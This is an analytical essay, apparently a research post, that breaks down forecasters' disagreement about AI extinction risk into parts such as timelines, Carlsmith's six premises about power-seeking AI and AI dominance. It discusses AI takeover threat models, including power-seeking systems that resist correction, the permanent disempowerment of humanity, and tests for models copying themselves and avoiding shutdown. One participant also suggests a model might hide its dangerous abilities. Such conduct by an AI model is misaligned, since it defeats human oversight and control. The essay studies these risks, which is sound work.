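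A more demanding milestone can therefore make timelines look more important even if nobody's beliefs change. Superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, with Bostrom's verdict as the test. They gave AI that could replace all labour a 13% chance by 2070, and an economic transformation a 3.75% chance. Doubts about whether the milestone would arrive explained 7% of the log gap for the tournament's AGI question, 18% for the survey's AGI question and half for TAI. The deadlines differ, but we would expect this increase if each milestone included more of the disagreement about how powerful AI will become.

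Another weakness of the TAI result is that it conflicts with the answers to a GDP question in the same survey. The Institute asked whether world GDP would exceed 115% of its previous peak in any year by 2100, which is the definition of TAI with thirty more years for it to happen. Consistent respondents would have given this at least as high a probability as TAI by 2070, so the medians should have been at least as high too. But the domain experts' median was 5%, compared with 15% for TAI by 2070, and the superforecasters' was 3%, compared with 3.75%. The words "transformative AI" seem to have made some people, especially experts, think of an event more likely than the one in the definition. On the plainly worded GDP question, the experts' median was only 1.7 times the superforecasters'.

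### Do the parts add up?

Each group's overall risk can be only roughly reproduced by multiplying its median answers. The superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI by 2070 times their 1% risk if it arrives gives 0.13%, which is 58% of their overall 0.225%. For experts, 20% times 6% gives 1.2%, which is 60% of their overall 2%. These proportions are sensible and nearly the same for both groups. The rest of the risk would have to come from AGI after 2070 or from weaker AI. The products also imply that the experts' estimate is 9.2 times the superforecasters', close to the actual 8.9, and that the chance of arrival accounts for 19% of the gap.

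The TAI figures do poorly on the same check. The superforecasters' figures multiply to less than 0.04%, or 17% of their overall risk, and the experts' to 0.45%, or 23% of theirs. Taken at face value, these results put about four fifths of the extinction risk that each group saw by 2100 in futures with no TAI by 2070. We therefore learn little about the whole gap by splitting the remaining fifth into the chance that TAI arrives and the danger if it does. This makes the 18% for AGI the better estimate, even though it comes from the same small sample.

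Rounding alone makes the share of the gap removed by assuming AGI imprecise. If the superforecasters' median assuming AGI had been 1.5% instead of 1%, the assumption would have removed 37% of the log gap. At 0.75%, it would have removed 5%.

### Extinction from any cause

The tournament's extinction question covered deaths caused by AI. In the survey, the Institute asked respondents to assume AGI by 2070 and then give "the probability of human extinction", without naming a cause. Anyone who read this literally would have included nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause.

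This could undermine the calculation. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction by 2100 from all causes were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The two groups gave the same figures in the survey after assuming AGI. If respondents did include every cause in the survey, assuming AGI may have left their estimates unchanged, and the apparent rise would come from adding the other causes. The assumption would then have removed none of the gap. By the same comparison, assuming TAI would have lowered the ratio from 6 to 3, removing 39% of the gap.

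The match may be a coincidence, because the all-cause 6% comes from experts in every field, while the conditional 6% comes from AI specialists. Superforecasters' median extinction estimates for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.09%, so causes other than AI should hardly have affected their 1% estimate for all causes. But adding their 0.38% for AI brings the total to only 0.47%, less than half of that 1%. Medians of separate risks need not add up to the median of the total, and people may also give higher numbers when a question doesn't specify a cause.

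Respondents had just spent months forecasting extinction from AI, so many probably assumed the new question was about AI too. If they did, the 18% figure does not need adjusting.

### An open arrival date, and no reward

Assuming AGI "by 2070" leaves the exact year open, so some exposure and preparation effects probably remain in the gap. We can roughly estimate their size from the forecasts for advanced AI. If we draw straight lines between the three points each group gave, the median date, assuming arrival by 2070, is about 2048 for the superforecasters and about 2040 for the domain experts. In McAleese's model, moving the date from 2048 to 2040 raises the risk from 24% to 32%, a factor of 1.33. That would account for another 13% of the log gap and raise the total for timelines from 18% to about 31%. The true effect may be smaller, because both groups thought AGI as the survey defined it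 was unlikely by 2070, and anyone who assumed it probably pictured it arriving close to that year.

Experts and superforecasters also seem to disagree about how quickly AGI would lead to disaster, which is separate from when it will arrive. When the period is extended from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk assuming AGI rises from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rises only from 6% to 7%. Experts apparently think that if AGI leads to extinction, it will usually do so within a few decades, while superforecasters seem to expect most of the danger later. Some of the superforecasters' increase could also come from another hundred years of risk from nuclear weapons and pandemics.

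Finally, the survey offered no rewards, and participants did not discuss their answers with each other. They answered the conditional questions once, whereas they had refined their original forecasts over four months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the survey was open, so some respondents may have been reacting to evidence that nobody had during the tournament. If ChatGPT made them more worried in general, part of the rise from 0.225% to 1% did not come from assuming AGI. It is hard to tell whether the release affected one group more than the other.

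### What participants thought they disagreed about

Each team summarised its members' arguments, which Hadshar sorts into six disputes. Only one, over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, is about timelines in the ordinary sense. The other five are about whether AI would have the means to cause a catastrophe, whether it would have a reason to, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether its goals would conflict with human ones, and whether people would give it control of critical systems.

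One team wrote that its members disagreed about timelines mainly because they considered different amounts of history. Those who expected AGI within a decade extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two. The others looked back over about 75 years of AI research and saw many optimistic predictions that had failed. Some participants also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, however large models became.

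The computing power needed for TAI was probably not the superforecasters' main doubt. Hadshar reports that their forecasts give about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 when put into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. That is roughly nine times the 3.75% that superforecasters gave when the Institute asked them about TAI directly. They may have rejected Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is enough. They may also have thought that even very capable AI would not make the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

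In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger calls disagreement about economic growth a key mechanism behind the groups' different beliefs about risk, because they were much closer on what AI would be able to do. The domain experts in the tournament gave a 25% chance that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. But the 25% is weak evidence. Only five of the domain experts who later took the survey had answered the growth question in the tournament, and their median was also 25%. When all 23 domain experts in the survey answered it, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%.

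McCluskey, the superforecaster who attributed about half of the dispute over AI's impact to different views of its power, met many colleagues who saw the latest progress as another round of hype. Some pointed out that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. One didn't see how an AI could ever understand causality, but softened after McCluskey recommended Judea Pearl's work on it. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, McCluskey notes that the groups hardly differed on how well AI would do on three benchmarks in 2030, and concludes that they disagreed about whether high scores indicate general intelligence or only systems tuned to narrow tasks.

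Another participant made the opposite complaint in the comments on the Astral Codex Ten essay: most people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their views. A biology expert admitted following everyone else on the AI questions. That person would not be among the AI domain experts, but answers like this make the forecasts behind the "all experts" figures less independent than they look. McCluskey and the biology expert both thought the tournament had too many questions. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

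The tournament had no question about superintelligence, so nobody can directly check how much of the gap came from different views of AI's eventual power. The Astral Codex Ten essay guesses that participants would have given superintelligence about a 50% chance if AGI arrived. If superforecasters gave it that chance and experts were certain of it, the difference would explain a factor of two, or about a third of the log gap in extinction risk by 2100. To explain half, experts would have to give superintelligence 2.8 times the probability superforecasters did. The survey's two questions about 15% growth gave ratios above and below that figure, 4 when the Institute called such growth transformative AI and 1.7 when it did not.

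## Forecasts of each step in an argument for catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AGI would cause a catastrophe. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, broke that question into smaller steps by asking superforecasters for a probability at each step of a published argument whose author had already given his own. The superforecasters thought the technology was more likely to arrive by the argument's deadline than he did, but they still thought catastrophe was much less likely.

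### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

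The danger comes from instrumental convergence, which would give an APS system with slightly wrong objectives a reason to seek power. Unlike a nuclear leak, which is only hard to clean up, such a system might act to stop people from fixing the problem.

Each premise has a deadline of 2070 and assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith based this on a personal forecast of AI progress and on research by colleagues.
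2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build them. The main doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning or strategic awareness.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many faults unless systems actively hid them.
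4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller accidents might prompt people to act first.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

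The six numbers multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios in which one of the premises is false, and considered the result tentative. It ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, paid Good Judgment $231,000 for the review. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters read the report and answered alone. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the medians of their final forecasts. The final column below splits the log gap by premise.

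| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith's figure ÷ theirs | Share of log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 | 100% |

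Timelines do not explain why the superforecasters gave a lower overall risk than Carlsmith. The superforecasters gave the timelines step a higher probability than his 65%, so adopting his figure would have lowered their overall risk and slightly widened the gap. They were also more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters, so they nearly agreed on the chance that misaligned AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. But Carlsmith thought a world that had allowed that much damage might well fail to recover, while the superforecasters gave it a 95% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment.

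The last premise depends partly on values. Someone might think the AI systems would build a good future themselves, or might define catastrophe differently. Without this premise, the gap is about tenfold, and disempowerment accounts for 89% of it.

### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

When asked directly for the chance that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, nearly five times the product of their answers on the individual premises. Carlsmith's estimate is about five times that 1%, so the gap is half as large on a log scale as when it is measured from the product. The table cannot show which premises' contributions to the gap should be reduced to account for this.

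One possible reason is that long chains of premises push estimates down, a worry often called the multi-stage fallacy. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and they are reluctant to write 97% for any step. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) makes the related point that a single probability does not separate what someone knows from what they don't. A forecaster who has no idea about a premise may write 50%. Three such answers multiply to 12.5%, and six to 1.6%.

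Soares raises this worry in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and uses only three premises, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total risk of 77%. But that higher estimate comes mostly from greater pessimism rather than from using fewer premises. When Carlsmith compressed his argument into three premises, he still got about 5%, though someone used to the six-step version might unconsciously make the two match.

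Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects that Carlsmith's report is framed around what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what must go right for the world to reach lasting safety. People may give lower risk estimates when catastrophe is the outcome that needs many steps. Participants in a discussion summarised in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* agreed that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism, but didn't think reversing it was the answer, since that would lean towards pessimism.

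The individual answers from September 2022 are a weak test of whether multiplying the steps biases the total downward. Of the 18 superforecasters who gave a single number for the overall risk, 13 gave almost exactly the product of their own six answers, so their totals can't independently check the multiplication. One other answer was an average of two separate forecasts. Of the remaining four, three gave totals higher than their products (5% instead of 0.007%, 15% instead of 0.4%, and 5% instead of 2.8%) and one gave a lower total (12% instead of 16%). This fits a downward bias, but it comes from only four people.

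Medians have a separate problem, which is that the product of the premise medians need not equal the median overall estimate. In September 2022, the product was 0.9% and the median overall estimate was 0.3%. By May 2023, the product had fallen to 0.2%, partly because the median for disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5%, while the median overall estimate had risen to 1%. Timelines explain little of the gap in either round. With the September medians, they account for −2% of the log gap and disempowerment accounts for 62%.

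The result also depends on the choice of average. Those 18 overall estimates have a median of about 0.3% but a mean of 2.6%, because a few people gave answers above 5%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, because a few high values dominate them. Still, these superforecasters' mean is about half of Carlsmith's estimate.

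### One author, writing in 2021

The table compares superforecasters with Carlsmith, a specialist in this argument whose background is in philosophy rather than engineering, and not with technical experts as a group. Twelve other reviewers, mostly philosophers and people working on AI safety, answered similar questions. Their median estimate was 70% for the timelines premise, still below the superforecasters' 80%, and about 3% for overall risk. Lifland and Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, both gave the timelines premise 65%, as Carlsmith did, but their overall risk estimates were 30% and 9%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

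The difference in dates is a bigger problem, because two years of AI progress, including the release of ChatGPT, separate the two columns of the table. Carlsmith might have put the probability of APS systems by 2070 above 65% in 2023. In May 2022 Carlsmith had already raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises. But even if Carlsmith had become certain that APS systems would arrive by 2070, that probability would be only 1.25 times the superforecasters' 80%. On a log scale, this would explain less than a tenth of the gap between overall estimates of 10% and 1%.

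### Only 40% for AGI

That limit depends on the 80% estimate, and the same superforecasters gave a much lower one for AGI. They put the chance that AGI will exist at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. In a 2023 post, Carlsmith calls the 40% and the 80% technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. AGI is broader than an APS system, and the AGI forecast requires that AGI exist, while the timelines premise requires only that building an APS system be feasible.

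If the superforecasters were thinking of something closer to AGI when they answered the later premises, 40% is a more relevant figure for timelines than 80%. Using 40% makes the log gap larger, and timelines then account for 12% of it, or 30% if the superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% is used as their overall risk.

Another question in the project makes timelines look more important, partly because it covers a longer period. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 7.9% risk by 2070 if APS systems arrive by then (5.1% ÷ 65%). With these conditional risks, the difference in timelines (65% versus 40%) would explain 64% of the remaining gap. But the superforecasters' estimate covers 130 more years than Carlsmith's. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters'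 conditional estimate of extinction was three times as high for 2200 as for 2100. If a third of the 6% risk falls before 2100, timelines account for about 26% of the gap, and for less if the comparison stops at 2070.

Because of the 2070 deadline, timing can also affect forecasts of the other premises. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and more than two thirds of that probability falls after 2043. Nobody asked them which year they had in mind for APS systems, but if it was similarly late, a disaster would have less time to grow into permanent disempowerment before the deadline. Some of the eightfold disagreement on that premise would then be about dates.

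### Superforecasters who know AI

Good Judgment labelled ten of the original 21 superforecasters as AI experts and the rest as non-experts. This is a rare chance to compare people with different knowledge of AI but similar forecasting skill. These are the medians from September 2022, before the group discussion:

| Question | AI experts (10) | Non-experts (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
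| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Overall risk | 0.15% | 0.2% to 0.4% |

The non-experts' overall risk is a range because three of them didn't give a single number. One wrote "20% or around 0%".

The experts thought APS systems by 2070 more likely than the non-experts did, as the timelines explanation predicts, but their estimates of overall risk were no higher. Both comparisons are weak evidence. If we pick one expert and one non-expert at random, the expert gives APS systems by 2070 the higher probability about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. With groups this small, chance alone typically moves that figure about 13 points away from 50%. The experts' estimates of overall risk ranged from zero to 15%, so we could easily miss an eightfold difference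 between the groups, like the one in the tournament. The "expert" label also covers both people who build AI systems and people who follow the field closely.

The largest difference is on the last premise, where the experts were far less inclined to call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large in any one row, but it is more likely to do so in at least one of seven. If the difference is real, the experts' low estimate of overall risk reflects their values or how they read the question, as well as what they know about AI.

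Across both groups, superforecasters who gave timelines a higher probability tended to give a higher overall risk. Among the 18 who gave a single number for overall risk, the rank correlation is 0.37 (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 0.7). Some correlation is inevitable, because most of them calculated overall risk by multiplying their probability for timelines by their other five answers.

### Carlsmith's response

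Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. In the 2023 post, he explains that he did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and that their track record is less proven on questions this far ahead. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk. Carlsmith saw even less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise, because it is partly a question of ethics.

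Carlsmith did accept that the result was evidence. Someone who would have become more worried if the superforecasters had given high numbers has to become a little less worried when they give low ones. The size of the change depends on how surprising the low numbers are, and Carlsmith had probably expected them.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from November 2025, Carlsmith still puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5%, because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, one of the frontier laboratories, to help design the character of its AI models, and expected to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. If that impression, formed before joining, is right, the people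 building these systems are typically less worried than someone who had spent years studying the argument from outside.

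## An eight-week debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument thought advanced AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, but saw much less danger in it. To look for the source of such disagreements, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views to debate each other in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration because the two sides had to work together to find evidence that might change their minds.

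The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had taken part in the 2022 tournament and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Several had strong forecasting records, so the debate did not simply set technical people against forecasters.

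The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's position. Sceptics also read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world GDP below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. These are the estimates of AI causing one by 2100:

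| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could state the other's best arguments well in a survey at the end.

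The strict definition makes the groups look further apart. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median was 167 times the sceptics'. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. That is still a 32-fold gap, though it is about a third smaller on a log scale.

### Capable AI and dominant AI

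Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median concerned participant gave it an 88% chance by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 90%. Doubts about whether capable AI will arrive therefore explain none of the gap between the groups' risk estimates. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's 88%, their risk estimates would fall slightly.

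This agreement is more striking because the organisers chose participants for their extreme views on risk. Such people should also differ unusually strongly on anything closely linked to risk. If doubt about capable AI were a main reason for low estimates, it should have shown up among these sceptics.

But the survey did not ask when before 2100 powerful AI would arrive, so the groups could still have expected different years of exposure and different amounts of time to prepare. Suppose the concerned participants expected it in 2035 and the sceptics in 2085. With a small, steady risk each year, the extra 50 years of exposure would raise the risk by a factor of about 4.3, or 29% of the log gap. Having less time to prepare could add to that. These dates are invented and deliberately far apart, so exposure probably explains less than 29%.

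The groups disagreed far more about when AI would become dominant. The survey asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and was as dominant over humans as humans were over other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

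This difference of 405 years could explain much of the gap in risk. Suppose AI must become dominant before it can cause an existential catastrophe, and that the concerned group gives dominance an 80% chance by 2100. Their 20% overall risk then implies a 25% risk if AI becomes dominant. The organisers did not ask for the sceptics' chance of dominance by 2100, but the calculation can be run for several values:

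| Sceptics' chance of dominant AI by 2100 | Implied risk if it becomes dominant | Share of log gap from dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 54% |
| 2% | 6% | 72% |
| 0.48% | 25% | 100% |

The 12% in the first row is roughly what a median date of 2450 implies if the chance of dominance is the same every year. Sceptics who expected that yearly chance to build up slowly would give less than 12%, and dominance would then explain more of the gap.

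But about half of the extinction risk the sceptics saw came from people deliberately misusing AI, which doesn't require AI to take over from humans. Their medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.03% from misuse, 0.02% from AI causing it intentionally and 0.01% from accidents and side effects. The concerned group's figures were 0.5%, 12% and 3%.

### Is dominance a timeline at all?

To forecast when AI will become dominant, people have to judge technical progress, but also whether companies and governments will deploy AI widely, whether people will keep control of it, and whether it will try to take control. Carlsmith treats a similar event, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, as a late step towards catastrophe, and that step accounted for most of the log gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. When forecasters are asked to date such an event, their disagreement about whether it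 will happen looks like a disagreement about timelines.

Forecasters can expect AI to become dominant without expecting a catastrophe. The concerned group's median date for AI dominance was 2045, yet they gave only a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Their median probability was 38% for a future in which people have deployed powerful AI and typical well-being is above 8 out of 10. Some participants said they would not necessarily regard AI's dominance as bad.

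The sceptics gave both kinds of reason for expecting a long delay between capable and dominant AI. Some reasons were about what AI could do. The sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars, and thought that physical skills would lag behind cognitive ones. Two said in follow-up interviews that learning from text would bring limited gains, and that they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. These are beliefs about timelines, though for a more demanding level of AI than the survey's "powerful AI".

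Other reasons were about what people would do with powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that it would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost, a collective decision or something else, compared with 4% for the median concerned forecaster. Some sceptics also expected AI to remain a tool, or to stay under the control of people and other AI systems. These expectations are already judgements about risk, even if the survey records them as a late date.

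The forecasters also disagreed about how quickly capable AI would improve itself. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Kim (all the names are aliases) argued that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. Computer chips, for example, help engineers design better chips. Kim added that AI companies could already hire many more clever people if they thought it worth the money. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that skilled researchers are scarce and slow to train, while AI researchers would be cheap to run in large numbers. Another sceptic, Dean, answered that data centres and chip factories would still take years to build. This disagreement is about timing in the ordinary sense, and it could explain a large difference in dates for AI dominance even if the forecasters agreed about AI's motives.

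One sceptic, James, said that for the 22nd to 24th centuries, "My view of AI x-risk would be substantially different." It is less clear how much timing explains other sceptics' views. In a recorded call, Wesley, a concerned participant, pressed the sceptic Blake on whether vastly more capable AI would be safe or wouldn't arrive this century. Blake did not rule out either possibility. Blake also doubted that people would invent adequate safeguards in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley could not see how these beliefs were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said this was perhaps fair.

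A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project objected to the wording of the dominance question. The reader wrote that it was unclear whether AI would count as dominant if people took advice from systems that truly served their interests, or if humans gradually merged with AI. The reader preferred to ask when AI's abilities would exceed those of present-day humans by as much as human abilities exceed those of field mice. Answers to that question would be much closer to a pure timeline. If the groups' dates were still centuries apart, timelines would explain a large part of the gap, but if the dates were close, most of the 405 years would reflect different views about control.

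### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer when the survey covered a wider range of harms over a longer period. The list comprised extinction caused by AI, the loss of more than half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 out of 10. (The middle country's score was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

| When one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
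|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a severe outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' first three rows, which are medians of separate answers, add up to nearly 40%, so the gap between the groups may be smaller than 10 percentage points.

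The wider list of harms does more to close the gap between the groups than the longer period does, so the convergence doesn't mainly show that sceptics expect the same danger to arrive later. The ratio between the groups' estimates falls from 167 for existential catastrophe by 2100 to 4.6 for the wider list by the same date, which removes 70% of the gap on a log scale. Extending the period to a thousand years lowers the ratio to 1.33 and removes another 24%.

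The two groups also had different harms in mind. The sceptics gave a median probability of 4% that human misuse of AI, such as a worldwide surveillance state, would cause a collapse in well-being before 2100, and 2.5% that AI would cause one without human direction. The concerned group's medians were lower, at 2% and 1%, and its estimates were mostly for extinction. The survey did not separate the harms after 2100, so it cannot show whether the sceptics expect extinction later or mainly expect more ways for well-being to collapse.

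### The search for cruxes

The project's main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of risk by 2100. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned 33 of these into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the risk that each person's estimates implied if the answer was no.

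One of the best questions for reducing disagreement concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting? Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with Blake and a concerned participant, Yael, the pair whose disagreement it would reduce by the median amount:

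| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael to 30.3 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. To weight the two results, the organisers combined Blake's and Yael's chances of a yes into a single figure of 22.17%, using the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is 1.0 point less than today, so learning the answer would close about 4.5% of the gap on average.

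Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would shrink by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. They took the percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement and appear to have reduced the 22.7-point gap by that percentage to get 21.48. Either way, answering the question would leave about 95% of the gap.

The gap narrows in percentage points only because the combined chance of a yes is lower than Yael's. Using Yael's own figures, the average future estimate is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as the starting estimate. Consistent forecasters can never expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. A consistent sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can also give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%. So the 5% result mainly reflects how little anyone could expect to learn by 2030, and does not mean that timelines explain 5% of the disagreement.

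The participants' answers about particular events are more informative about timelines. If AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would be 25%, compared with 16% if it could not. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% either way. Average US growth of at least 4% a year up to 2030 would change neither group's median. Evidence of faster progress alone would therefore do little to bring these sceptics closer to the concerned group.

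Evidence of dangerous behaviour would change the sceptics' estimates more. If METR or a similar group did find the three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% according to the main tables, or to 0.25% according to an appendix. The concerned participants disagreed about what the same result would mean. Xander would add ten points to a 35% estimate because the result implied shorter timelines, as the timelines explanation predicts. Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a model with these abilities would probably reveal them openly only if it were safe.

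### Assuming transformative growth

One of the four longer questions was whether world GDP would grow fast enough in any year by 2070 to meet the definition of transformative AI used in the survey after the 2022 tournament. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

Assuming this growth happens, the groups' medians for existential catastrophe become 26% and 0.5%. The ratio between them falls from 167 to 52, which removes 23% of the gap on a log scale. The same assumption removed half of the gap in extinction estimates after the tournament, so it explains less of the disagreement between these more extreme groups. Both figures depend on a few people. Only five of the 11 sceptics thought such growth would raise the risk, while four thought it made no difference and two thought it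 would lower it.

The concerned group was also split. Five participants expected more risk if the growth happened, and six expected less. Vincent's estimate would be 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because Vincent thought AI that transformed the economy would probably be powerful enough to destroy the world. Stella's would be 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it. The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so she thought growth that counted would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. Her reasoning may also explain why the tournament's experts feared a world with transformative AI less than one with AGI.

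Across all 22 participants, expecting transformative growth correlated at 0.72 with estimates of existential risk. The selection of participants inflates this correlation, so it is weaker support for the timelines explanation than it looks. The organisers had brought together two groups from opposite ends of the range of opinion on risk and left out everyone in between. Any belief on which the groups differed sharply would correlate highly with risk estimates, whether or not it influenced those estimates.

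With so few participants, many results about individual questions are also fragile. In one question, participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if two escalating AI disasters happened by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% when participants spent an hour on almost the same question.

### What would change superforecasters' minds

*Conditional Trees*, a related project by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), tested more questions of this kind. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then forecast how the answer to each would change their own estimates. The researchers scored each question by how much a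 person would learn from its answer on average, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI causes extinction.

The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. A question from an existing forecasting site about machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. This fits the sceptics' answers in the eight-week debate, where demonstrations of harm mattered more than new abilities. But the score also depends on how likely people think each answer is, so a question can score low because they already feel sure of the answer. And a question about revenue from deep learning, which partly measures how fast the technology is spreading, had the third-highest score, at 1.68%.

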